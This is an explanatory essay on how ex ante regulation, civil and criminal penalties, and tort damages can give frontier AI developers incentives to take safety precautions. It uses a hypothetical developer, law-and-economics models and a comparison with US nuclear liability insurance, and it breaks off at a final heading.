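# Regulation, Penalties and Damages: Three Ways the Law Can Make AI Developers Safer

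## The three channels and the law behind them

AI developers are the companies that train and release artificial intelligence models. The largest, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. A model can hurt people by malfunctioning or by helping someone who intends harm. A developer can lower both risks by testing a model before release, building in safeguards and protecting the model from theft. These measures take money and time, so a company racing its competitors may be tempted to skip some of them.

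The law can push AI developers towards safety in roughly three ways. Lawmakers can require safety practices in advance, which is ex ante regulation. The state can fine or prosecute a company that has broken the law, which is an ex post penalty. And a court can order a company to pay damages to the people it has harmed. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), an article on the legal site Lawfare, sets out this division in a diagram caption. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale, and the other two work with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit.

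### One skipped test

Suppose a state passes a statute requiring every frontier developer to test each new model before release to see whether it can write self-spreading malware. The developer must also fix any problems found. Pellam, an invented developer, is behind a rival and skips the test. Four months after the release, a criminal uses Pellam's model to write a worm that shuts down the cooling at a frozen-food company's warehouses, and $40 million of food spoils.

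The first channel is regulation. The legislature writes the testing rule and an agency checks whether developers follow it. The rule applies before anyone is hurt, and Pellam pays only for the test. A stricter version would require Pellam to get a licence from the agency before releasing the model, and the agency would refuse one without a test result. Without a licence requirement, the rule protects the frozen-food company only if Pellam obeys it or an official notices a violation in time.

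Pellam is in breach from the day of the release, and the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, a fine that a public authority seeks in a civil case. The attorney general has to prove that Pellam skipped the test but not that the model hurt anyone. The money goes to the state. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act contains a real provision of this kind, *Section 1427 Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026). From January 2027, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to report a safety incident and failing to follow the developer's own published safety framework.

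A criminal fine also goes to the state, but the case is harder to win because a prosecutor has to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, usually including what the accused knew or intended. A person who is convicted can also go to prison. If a manager at Pellam had forged a test report for the agency, that could well be a crime. Forgetting the test probably would not be a crime unless the legislature had made it one.

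Damages require a victim, here the frozen-food company, which sues Pellam in a civil court and keeps the money if it wins. Compensatory damages cover its loss of $40 million. Punitive damages are an additional sum meant to punish and deter.

| | Who acts | When | What they must prove | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante regulation | Legislature and agency | Before release | Nothing; Pellam must show that it complies | Nobody |
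| Civil penalty | Attorney general or regulator | After the breach | That Pellam broke the law | The state |
| Criminal fine | Prosecutor | After the offence | The offence, beyond reasonable doubt | The state |
| Compensatory damages | The victim | After the harm | Duty, breach, causation and loss | The victim |
| Punitive damages | The victim | After the harm | All of that, plus malice or recklessness | The victim |

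Pellam could owe every one of these sums for the same skipped test.

### Penalties where no AI rule exists

The caption by van der Merwe and colleagues describes a penalty as what follows when a company fails to carry out a required safety practice, but officials can also punish companies under older laws that apply to everybody. Pellam could face such punishment even without the testing statute. If its website promised "rigorously tested" models, an attorney general could call that a deceptive claim and seek civil penalties under a consumer-protection statute. If one of its models broke into somebody's computer, prosecutors could turn to computer-crime law. Officials can also sue to stop a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or comfort, and in many states creating one is an offence.

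An ex post penalty is better understood as the state's punishment for breaking any law, not only a law about AI safety. Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, reported in August 2026 that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios took the request as a sign of possible scrutiny under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. It also counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations ranging from wrongful death to "dangerous public nuisance". A request to preserve documents is not a fine, however, and it is uncertain whether laws this old fit the behaviour of an AI model.

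### What an injured person has to prove

Tort law lets victims of wrongful harm sue for damages. Judges made most of it, case by case, and each US state has its own version. Its default standard is negligence, under which a defendant pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

The frozen-food company must first show that Pellam owed it a duty, which is usually easy. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. Everyone owes this duty to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract, so it doesn't matter that the frozen-food company never bought anything from Pellam.

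The duty is much narrower for purely financial loss and for emotional injury. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives two examples. In one, a careless developer's AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer. In the other, a careless developer's model talks to a child in a highly sexualised way and causes severe distress. Under existing negligence doctrine, neither victim could recover from the developer or anybody else. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black-hole" and wants courts to fix it by recognising a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be torts or crimes if a person did them.

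Breach is the failure to take reasonable care. Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law that Open Casebook quotes in *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, lists the main factors: how likely harm was, how severe it would foreseeably be, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. Lawyers often write this as a comparison. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm that it would prevent and L the size of the loss, then leaving the precaution out is negligent when

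B < P × L

Say Pellam's test would have cost $500,000 and removed a one-in-200 chance of a $400 million loss. P × L is then $2 million, four times the cost of the test, so skipping it was negligent. Juries seldom do sums like this, and nobody knows P with any confidence for a new AI model. Juries hear from experts instead, and many of the experts on frontier models have professional or social ties to the companies that make them.

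Breach can also be expensive to prove, because the developer holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer breach from a model's behaviour alone when the model has plainly malfunctioned. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can already infer fault without examining the software in some cases, such as when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light.

Causation may be the hardest part of the frozen-food company's case. The company has to show that the worm came from Pellam's model, that the criminal could not easily have produced it without the model, and that the skipped test would have led Pellam to fix the problem. Many victims could not prove that much. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved, let alone which one.

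The harm must also have been foreseeable. This matters most when a third person misuses the model, because courts tend to excuse a defendant that could not have foreseen the misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts would let such claims go ahead, since AI researchers and the companies themselves have warned publicly about misuse. But they also call foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable concept", and some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from suits over predictable misuse. Whether Pellam wins might therefore depend on which state's courts hear the case.

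Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts impose it on a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the danger is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Training a frontier model is uncommon and may prove very dangerous. But courts rarely add to the list, and they usually decline to apply this kind of strict liability to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that saw AI as socially useful were unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law.

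Product liability covers harm from defective products. It mixes strict rules with rules close to negligence, in proportions that vary from state to state, though people often describe it simply as strict. It applies to AI only if a model is a "product" and not a service, and according to Ramakrishnan no state court has clearly settled that question for software. Even if models counted as products, liability would depend on sale or commercial distribution, so it would not cover harm from a model that the developer is still using internally or that has been stolen. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is, for now, the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

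Punitive damages require more than carelessness. American courts generally reserve them for defendants who meant harm or consciously disregarded a known danger, and many states demand "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the ordinary civil one and the criminal one. The Supreme Court has also limited their size, indicating in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards far above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. Punitive damages are unlikely if Pellam's staff overlooked the test. They would be more likely if a manager had written an email predicting that the model would fail the test and ordering the release anyway.

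### When a developer breaks a safety statute

The testing statute matters to the frozen-food company as well as to the attorney general, because American courts use safety statutes to decide what reasonable care means, under a doctrine called negligence per se. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and the victim belongs to the class of people it was meant to protect. The jury then does not need to weigh burdens against risks, because the legislature has already done so.

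States differ in how much force they give the rule. In California, a violation raises a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by proving an excuse. The standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), directs jurors to find a defendant negligent if it broke the law and the violation was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The presumption can decide a case, as *Drury v. Ryan*, a California car-crash case summarised in Horvitz & Levy's *Negligence per se instruction required* (2025), shows. The trial judge read the jury the relevant traffic law but refused to give CACI No. 418. The jury cleared the driver, and the Court of Appeal reversed.

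The victim must still prove causation, and must also show that the statute was meant to protect this kind of victim from this kind of harm. In the classic English case, *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner ignored an order to carry animals in pens, and the sea washed the claimant's sheep overboard. The claimant lost because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading among the animals. Pellam could try a similar argument. If the legislature had passed the testing statute to protect hospitals and power grids, a frozen-food company would fall outside the protected class.

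Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, argues that this shouldn't save Pellam. By requiring the test, the legislature has judged that its cost is lower than the risk to hospitals and power grids alone. Pellam's general duty of care covers everybody whom it foreseeably endangers, and adding the risk to frozen-food companies can only make the test more worthwhile:

if B < PL(hospitals and grids), then B < PL(hospitals and grids) + PL(everyone else)

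Some courts have reached the same result. In *Harned v. Dura Corp.* (1983), Alaska's supreme court let a man injured by a tank at a private workplace rely on a safety standard for places of public assembly. Geistfeld concedes that many more cases follow the narrower textbook rule.

The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* excuses a defendant for violating a statute if they took reasonable care to comply, if a confusingly presented requirement misled them, or if complying would have been more dangerous than the violation. Confusion could be a promising excuse for developers while AI statutes are new.

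A legislature can also refuse to give victims a private right of action, which is a right to sue over the violation itself. New York's statute creates no such right. But California courts, at least, treat negligence per se as a presumption within an ordinary negligence case, not as a separate claim. On that reasoning, a victim of a New York violation could still sue for negligence and use the breach as evidence. The argument would be stronger if the developer had skipped a safety measure than if it had failed to publish a document, since a missing document rarely causes an injury.

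Voluntary standards can have a similar but weaker effect. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies this to AI, arguing that the risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, could already carry legal weight even though no company has to adopt it.

### When a developer obeys one

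Now suppose Pellam ran the test and the model passed, but a criminal still used it to write the worm, with a method the test did not cover. Pellam would tell the court that it did everything the law required. In most states, compliance is evidence of reasonable care, but the jury may still find that a careful developer would have done more, for instance by watching for accounts that were plainly building malware.

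The usual source for this rule is the Supreme Court's 1892 decision in *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives*. The railway argued that it could not have been negligent because it had taken the precautions that a statute required at a crossing. The Court disagreed, because no legislature can settle in advance what ordinary care will require in every case. Since then, courts have mostly treated safety rules as a minimum.

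Critics have long found this lopsided, since a defendant can lose a case by breaking a rule but cannot win one just by following it. In 1991 a study for the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, called for a wider compliance defence, arguing that regulators know more than juries and consider the whole field. Geistfeld replies that courts defer to the regulator whether the rule was broken or followed, and that the outcomes differ because most rules address only part of the danger. If the testing rule covers one risk and Pellam's duty of care covers two, a court cannot use the rule to determine how much Pellam should have spent on both.

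Compliance should therefore be a complete defence when regulators considered the whole danger and rejected the precaution the victim now argues for because it was too costly. Geistfeld accepts this, and courts have sometimes ruled this way. The defence weakens if a better precaution appears later, the rejected one becomes cheap, or people learn of a new risk. In frontier AI, any of these could happen within months of a rule's adoption.

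Legislatures can change these defaults. They can make compliance a full shield against damages claims, and Congress can displace state tort law altogether. Van der Merwe and colleagues advise caution about such shields. They regard regulation and tort liability as complements, because the threat of damages gives a developer a further reason to meet or exceed the required standards, and the standards give courts a baseline for reasonable care. If forced to choose, the three would probably choose regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would instead put liability first. Ramakrishnan has since moved further towards regulation, warning that the fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' dangers. Ramakrishnan now describes a robust regime of ex ante rules as "urgently required".

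## What economics predicts about each channel

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether damages or regulation should do most of the work. Economists have argued over the same choice for other dangerous activities since the 1970s, mostly with simple models in which a company weighs the cost of being careful against the cost of being careless. Accidents are expensive and so is preventing them, and the aim is to keep the total as low as possible. If a company spends x on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident would do, the sum to minimise is

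x + p(x)h

In this sense, the law works well when a company that looks only at its own costs chooses the x that is best for everyone.

### Choosing between regulation and liability

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that affect the choice between liability and regulation: whether the state or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He was writing about ordinary accidents and pollution, but all four factors apply to frontier developers.

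The main argument for liability is that it leaves decisions about care to the people closest to the danger, who tend to know most about it. A company that expects to pay damages decides for itself how much care is worthwhile. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in a back garden, where no agency could know the chance that the tree will hit the neighbour's garage. By contrast, officials can easily find out the right way to pasteurise milk and require everybody to follow it. Nobody knows much about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but a frontier developer has some of the tree-feller's advantage, since its staff know how they trained the model, where its safeguards fail and what better ones would cost. However, a government may know more about the criminals and foreign spies who would misuse the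 model, and it can compare the test results of several competitors.

The ability to pay matters because a court cannot collect more than a company has. A company is judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages it might owe, and any part of a loss beyond its assets and insurance does nothing to deter it. Shavell mentions dam collapses, hotel fires and nuclear accidents as events that can cause losses greater than the responsible party's assets. The largest AI developers could pay for many ordinary injuries, but probably not for a pandemic engineered with a model's help.

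Companies escape lawsuits when harm is hard to trace, slow to appear or spread across many people. If a criminal uses a model to steal $50 from each of a million people, few of them will find it worth suing, even if they learn which model it was. If a chatbot gives one user dangerous medical advice, that user has a transcript as evidence and a much better chance of suing successfully.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after somebody is hurt. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that officials ordinarily check compliance whether or not any harm occurs. If an accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, an inspector who visits annually will make about a hundred visits for every lawsuit. For frontier AI this advantage may be small, because there are few developers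 to inspect and a single disaster could produce an enormous number of claims. Shavell makes a similar exception for industrial pollution that affects millions of people.

On these tests, liability is suited to injuries that a victim can trace to a solvent developer, while regulation is suited to catastrophes and harms that nobody can trace. Shavell thought that the law in other fields roughly followed this pattern, though interest groups had also shaped it.

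### What a fine has to be

Suppose Pellam could spend $32 million a year on guarding its newest model against theft. A thief could strip out the safeguards and use the model in an attack that does $2 billion of damage. The spending would cut the yearly chance of such an attack from 3% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $60 million a year to $20 million, and Pellam should take the precaution because this $40 million reduction is greater than the $32 million cost.

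This is the B < P × L comparison from negligence law, known as the Hand rule after Judge Learned Hand, who stated it in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In that case, a barge had broken loose and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Modern economists apply the rule to each extra dollar of care. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test was somewhat different.

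If a statute required the precaution and inspectors never missed a breach, Pellam would have to spend the $32 million. Inspectors do miss breaches, however, so Pellam's managers may ask what skipping the precaution would really cost them. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard answer. In Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, the deterrent is the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the fine. If officials detect one breach in ten, a fine deters Pellam only when

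10% × fine > $32 million

so the fine has to exceed $320 million. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation would have an expected value of $100,000.

To set the fine this way, officials need to know what the precaution costs. They often don't, but they can base the fine on the harm instead. *Deterrence and Damages*, a Michigan Law Review article, gives the usual formula, which it calls the "multiplier principle." The penalty should equal the harm from the violation divided by the probability of punishment. Pellam's breach causes $40 million of expected harm, so the fine would be $400 million. Pellam would compare a $32 million precaution with a $40 million expected fine and buy the precaution. If the precaution cost $45 million, Pellam would risk the fine, and that would be the better outcome because the precaution would cost more than the harm it prevented.

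Careful companies are usually less likely to be caught than careless ones, so the formula's effect on a company depends on whether the multiplier reflects that company's own chance of punishment or the average chance for all defendants.

Becker's approach also suggests a way to save money on enforcement. *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment*, a set of lecture notes from Amherst College, adds up three social costs: the damage that offences do, the expense of catching offenders and the cost of the punishment itself. A fine costs society almost nothing as a punishment, since the money only changes hands. A state could therefore halve its inspections and double its fines, and a $640 million fine with a 5% chance of detection would deter Pellam just as much as a $320 million fine with a 10% chance. But a fine can't take more than Pellam has, so if Pellam is worth $1 billion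 and officials catch fewer than 3.2% of breaches, no fine is large enough to deter it.

### What damages do when victims sometimes lose

Under strict liability, Pellam expects to pay $60 million a year without the precaution and $20 million with it. The $40 million it saves equals the reduction in expected harm, so Pellam buys the precaution. The court only has to measure the harm, not the precaution's cost or effectiveness. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, counts this as a major advantage of strict liability over both negligence and regulation.

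Now suppose that only half of victims win, because the other half cannot show whose model the attacker used. Pellam's expected damages fall to $30 million without the precaution and $10 million with it. The precaution now saves Pellam only $20 million in damages but costs $32 million, so Pellam doesn't take it and victims face the higher risk.

Larger damages can correct this. If a defendant pays for harm h with probability q, raising the award to (1/q)h makes its expected payment h. Here q is one half, so the court should double the award to $4 billion, which restores the $40 million incentive. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, conclude that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. Shavell's example is a firm that dumps toxic waste at night. A firm that causes harm in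 plain view should pay only compensation, since a larger award could lead it to take precautions that cost more than they are worth.

This is very different from the law's test of malice or recklessness, and courts also consider the defendant's wealth. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that punitive damages do much to punish a corporation, because shareholders and customers usually bear the cost and the employees at fault may not.

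The constitutional limit on punitive damages also restricts the multiplier. With nine dollars of punitive damages for each dollar of compensation, the defendant pays ten dollars in total, which is enough if victims win at least one case in ten. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, the Supreme Court set a limit of one to one for maritime cases, which is enough only if victims win at least half. *Punitive Damages by Numbers* criticises that limit because the Court based it on the median ratio in samples of past verdicts, which doesn't measure how often a particular kind of defendant escapes liability.

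### When the company cannot pay

Suppose instead that victims always win but Pellam has only $1 billion. An accident would cost Pellam everything it has and leave the victims $1 billion short. Pellam would expect to pay $30 million without the precaution and $10 million with it, so the incentive is again $20 million. Doubling the damages would not increase this incentive, because Pellam could not pay even the original award in full.

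A fine can make up the difference, even if it is far smaller than the harm. Pellam needs another $12 million of incentive, so if the chance of detection is 10%, a fine above $120 million would be enough. (The figure is slightly higher if an accident has already used up the money that would pay the fine.) Pellam can afford $120 million, and the state can collect it in a year without an accident.

Shavell discusses other remedies. Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and adjust the premium. Lawmakers could also hold a second company liable if it has some control over the first. Prison may deter managers who have little to lose financially. The state could also charge Pellam a yearly tax equal to the expected harm, $60 million without the precaution and $20 million with it. A company worth $1 billion could pay either amount, so the tax would restore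 the full $40 million incentive to take the precaution. But the tax authority would have to know the probabilities in advance, while a court can wait to see what harm occurs.

### How negligence changes the sums

Under negligence, buying the precaution would count as reasonable care, so Pellam would owe no damages, even for the $20 million a year in accidents that the precaution would not prevent. The precaution therefore saves Pellam $60 million a year in expected damages, compared with $40 million under strict liability. Because the saving is larger, negligence can still give Pellam enough reason to buy the precaution when some victims lose their cases or the company cannot pay all it owes.

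| Pellam's situation | Incentive under strict liability | Extra fine needed | Incentive under negligence | Extra fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays in full | $40m | None | $60m | None |
| Pays in full half the time | $20m | Above $120m | $30m | Above $20m |
| Always liable, but has only $1bn | $20m | Above $120m | $30m | Above $20m |
| Liable half the time and has only $1bn | $10m | Above $220m | $15m | Above $170m |

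The precaution costs $32 million in every row, and the fines assume a 10% chance of detection. If victims always win, strict liability alone gives Pellam enough reason to take the precaution only if it has at least $1.6 billion in assets, compared with about $1.07 billion under negligence.

These figures assume that Pellam pays for every accident that follows a skipped precaution, but one in three of those accidents would have happened anyway. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable if it more probably than not caused the loss. The probability that Pellam caused each accident is two in three, so it pays for them all. If the precaution had cut the risk only from 3% to 2%, that probability would be one in three. Pellam could then win every case and would have no reason to take a precaution that saves $20 million a year. Shavell describes an alternative in which courts award damages in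 proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the loss. In the original example, Pellam would pay two-thirds of each loss, and its incentive to take the precaution would be $40 million.

Negligence also does little to limit how much of a dangerous activity a company does. Suppose that releasing the model is worth $45 million a year to Pellam before any spending on safety. The precaution costs $32 million and the remaining accidents cost $20 million, so the release costs more in total than it is worth. Under strict liability, Pellam would bear both costs and so would not release the model. Under negligence, it would pay only for the precaution, so it would release the model and leave the victims to bear the $20 million. A safety regulation has the same weakness if it governs only how a developer releases its models and not whether it should release them.

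### Why use two channels at once?

The $1 billion version of Pellam needed both damages and a fine. Economists have built several models of when a combination like this works better than a single channel, and they disagree about why it does.

In Shavell's 1983 model of using regulation and liability together, companies differ in how much harm they could do. Each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how this varies across the industry and must set one standard for everybody. The best single standard suits the average company, so it forces safer companies to spend too much on safety and lets more dangerous ones spend too little. Liability adjusts to each company's danger, but it is too weak because some victims never sue and some companies cannot pay.

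Shavell models an industry in which companies' potential harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000, and the chance of an accident falls with spending on care, x, according to p(x) = e^(−0.1x). Ideal spending ranges from about $69 for the company with the least potential harm to about $92 for the company with the most. A regulator acting alone would require every company to spend $86.12. Adding liability changes the best standard as follows.

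| Each company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better channel if used alone | Best standard alongside liability | Companies the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those with potential harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those with potential harm below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

With strong liability, the regulator can lower the standard to $70. This spares the safest companies some wasteful spending, and the dangerous ones still spend more than $70 because they fear damages. With weak liability, the threat of damages doesn't lead any company to do more than the standard requires. If every victim sued and every company could pay in full, the regulator could drop the standard.

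Shavell then supposes that the regulator knows something about the danger that the companies don't. If the danger is much greater than the companies believe, they will be too careless even when they expect to pay for all the harm they cause, which strengthens the case for regulation. If it is much smaller, they may already be too careful, and a standard would make matters worse. This may be the most useful part of the model for frontier AI, where a government could learn of a threat it cannot explain publicly.

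Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, find a different reason for using both. In their model companies can pay and victims do sue, but nobody knows in advance how much care a court will demand. A company minimises

C(x) + A(x)R(x)

where C is the cost of care, A is the expected cost of accidents and R is the chance that a court will find the company's care inadequate. Extra care makes accidents less costly, and it also makes a finding of negligence less likely. When companies have a fairly good idea of the legal standard, a little extra care buys a lot of protection from liability, so they tend to do too much. When the standard is very uncertain, a little extra care hardly changes the odds in court, so they tend to do too little. Kolstad and colleagues mention car accidents as a case of low uncertainty and genetic engineering as one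 of high uncertainty. Frontier AI surely belongs with genetic engineering for now.

When companies are unsure how much care a court will demand, a minimum standard helps even if they already exceed it, because it rules out the most lenient verdicts. Suppose a company thinks a court is equally likely to demand care of level 1, 2, 3 or 4. If it chooses level 2, it has a one-in-two chance of falling short. If the law then sets a minimum of 2, the court can demand only level 2, 3 or 4, and the chance rises to two in three. The company may respond by moving to level 3. This reasoning fits the American courts' habit of treating safety rules as a minimum. When companies are already too careful, however, the minimum wastes more money.

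The argument in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* was incomplete, and Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) added a premise in a comment that they considered mild but necessary to complete it. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, made the more basic objection that the regulator in the original model could achieve the ideal level of care alone, so there was no reason to have liability.

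Schmitz also thought that Shavell's result depended on courts repeatedly making the same mistake, which is to award victims only their losses even though some defendants escape liability. If courts corrected for this with the multiplier, and every company had the same wealth, either regulation or liability alone would always be at least as good as both together. Regulation would be best for an industry of poor companies, and liability for an industry of rich ones.

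Combining regulation and liability can still be better than using either alone when companies differ in wealth. Poor companies do only what the minimum standard requires because damages barely deter them, while some rich ones do more because they could lose a great deal. If the regulator could set a separate standard for each level of wealth, the advantage would disappear again, since it could regulate the poor companies and leave the rich ones to liability alone. The American frontier AI statutes instead put their heaviest duties on developers with large revenues. That makes sense if richer developers train more dangerous models, a possibility that Schmitz's model excludes by treating wealth and potential harm as unrelated.

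Death and serious injury are another reason to combine the channels, because no award fully compensates the victim. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that negligence alone can be inefficient in these cases and that adding regulation may help. Courts also tend to base damages for a death on lost earnings, so awards for children and old people can be low. Shavell suggests adding fines to damages, which would increase deterrence without changing what the family receives.

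Although the models of Shavell, Kolstad and colleagues, and Schmitz differ, in all three the best regulatory standard is usually lower when damages also encourage care than when regulation acts alone. A modest AI safety statute may therefore be sensible if developers also face a serious threat of damages. If lawmakers then shielded those developers from liability, they would have to raise the statute's standard to keep the same level of safety.

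### Do companies respond this way?

Economists have tested parts of this theory on harms that happen often enough to measure. They can't run a similar test on frontier AI developers because there are too few of them and catastrophic accidents are too rare.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used a natural experiment to compare 409 Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with no sign of lost jobs or sales.

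Fines seem to influence companies that weren't fined. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. They found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, and that other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Becker's theory can explain this if the fine persuaded managers at other mills that the regulator was more likely to punish them too.

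The evidence on damages is less encouraging. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, used records of elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990, while some states were limiting malpractice liability. Reforms that directly reduced liability pressure on doctors and hospitals cut spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. The threat of lawsuits had led to more treatment, but much of the extra treatment apparently did patients little good. Kolstad and colleagues' model predicts this kind of excess when the legal standard is slightly uncertain.

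Companies also appear to take less care when they have less to lose. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, examined a 1998 Supreme Court decision that better protected some parent companies from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The affected subsidiaries increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution controls, not because they produced more. An AI developer could create the same problem by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law let victims collect from the parent.

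## Nuclear power: licences, compulsory insurance and capped liability

A reactor accident could do more damage than the reactor's operator could pay for. In the 1950s this kept American utilities from building nuclear plants, because they wanted insurance and no insurer would sell it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the federal regulator, describes the law's two aims as ensuring compensation for victims and removing a barrier to private investment. The Act requires operators to carry insurance, caps their liability and ties both to a federal licence. *Catastrophic Liability* calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

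### Licences, inspections and penalties

Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency. Its staff review a plant's design before construction and inspect the plant for as long as it runs. The industry pays for this supervision through fees on licence holders and applicants, which by law must recover nearly all of the agency's budget, apart from some excluded items (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026*).

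The Atomic Energy Act allows civil penalties under section 234 and criminal prosecution under section 223 for operators that break the rules. The insurance rules, set out in eCFR's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*, are based partly on the same two sections, so letting the cover lapse could be an offence. The Commission can also revoke an operator's licence, which stops the reactor from earning any revenue.

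Federal law bars states from regulating nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court held in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) that state damages law still applies. The case concerned Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a federally licensed plant in Oklahoma who was contaminated with plutonium. According to FindLaw's case summary, a jury had awarded both compensatory and punitive damages under Oklahoma law.

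### Who pays after an accident

Private insurance is the first source of compensation after a nuclear accident. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of liability cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, updated in 2025. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, requires operators of large reactors to buy as much cover as private insurers will sell at a reasonable price, so the figure isn't an estimate of what an accident would cost. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The average site paid it about $1.5 million in 2025.

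If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of every reactor in the country share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer can raise about $15 billion. Owners pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident. If an owner can't pay, the Commission can pay instead and take a claim over the owner's plant and revenues.

Reactor owners can pay in instalments. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the yearly limit at $24.7 million per reactor, or about $2.3 billion for the whole industry, and warns that the limit could slow payments to the public. To avoid a delay, the Commission can ask Congress to advance the money, which the owners later repay with interest.

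| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The damaged site's insurer | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
| A 5% surcharge on those premiums | The same owners | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Liability is capped at the sum of the first three layers, a little over $16 billion. If the damage exceeds the cap, Congress has promised to take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public. The President would have to propose compensation plans within 90 days of a court finding that the damage might exceed the cap. Congress could tax reactor owners to pay for a plan, but it has not committed to any sum or source of money.

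Taxpayers originally backed the cover that the industry pool now provides. In 1957 the government promised up to $500 million on top of about $60 million in private insurance. Congress' *Public Law 94-197* (1975) began to phase out that promise and make reactor owners cover one another. According to the 1985 court ruling *In Re Three Mile Island Litigation*, each reactor's share was at first only $5 million and the overall ceiling stayed at $560 million. Congress raised the share to $63 million in 1988, and further increases and inflation have brought it to today's figure. European countries kept public money in their schemes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that under the Paris Convention at least €700 million comes from private insurance, €500 million from the national layer and €300 million from a layer that member states back jointly.

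### Fault, deadlines and punitive damages

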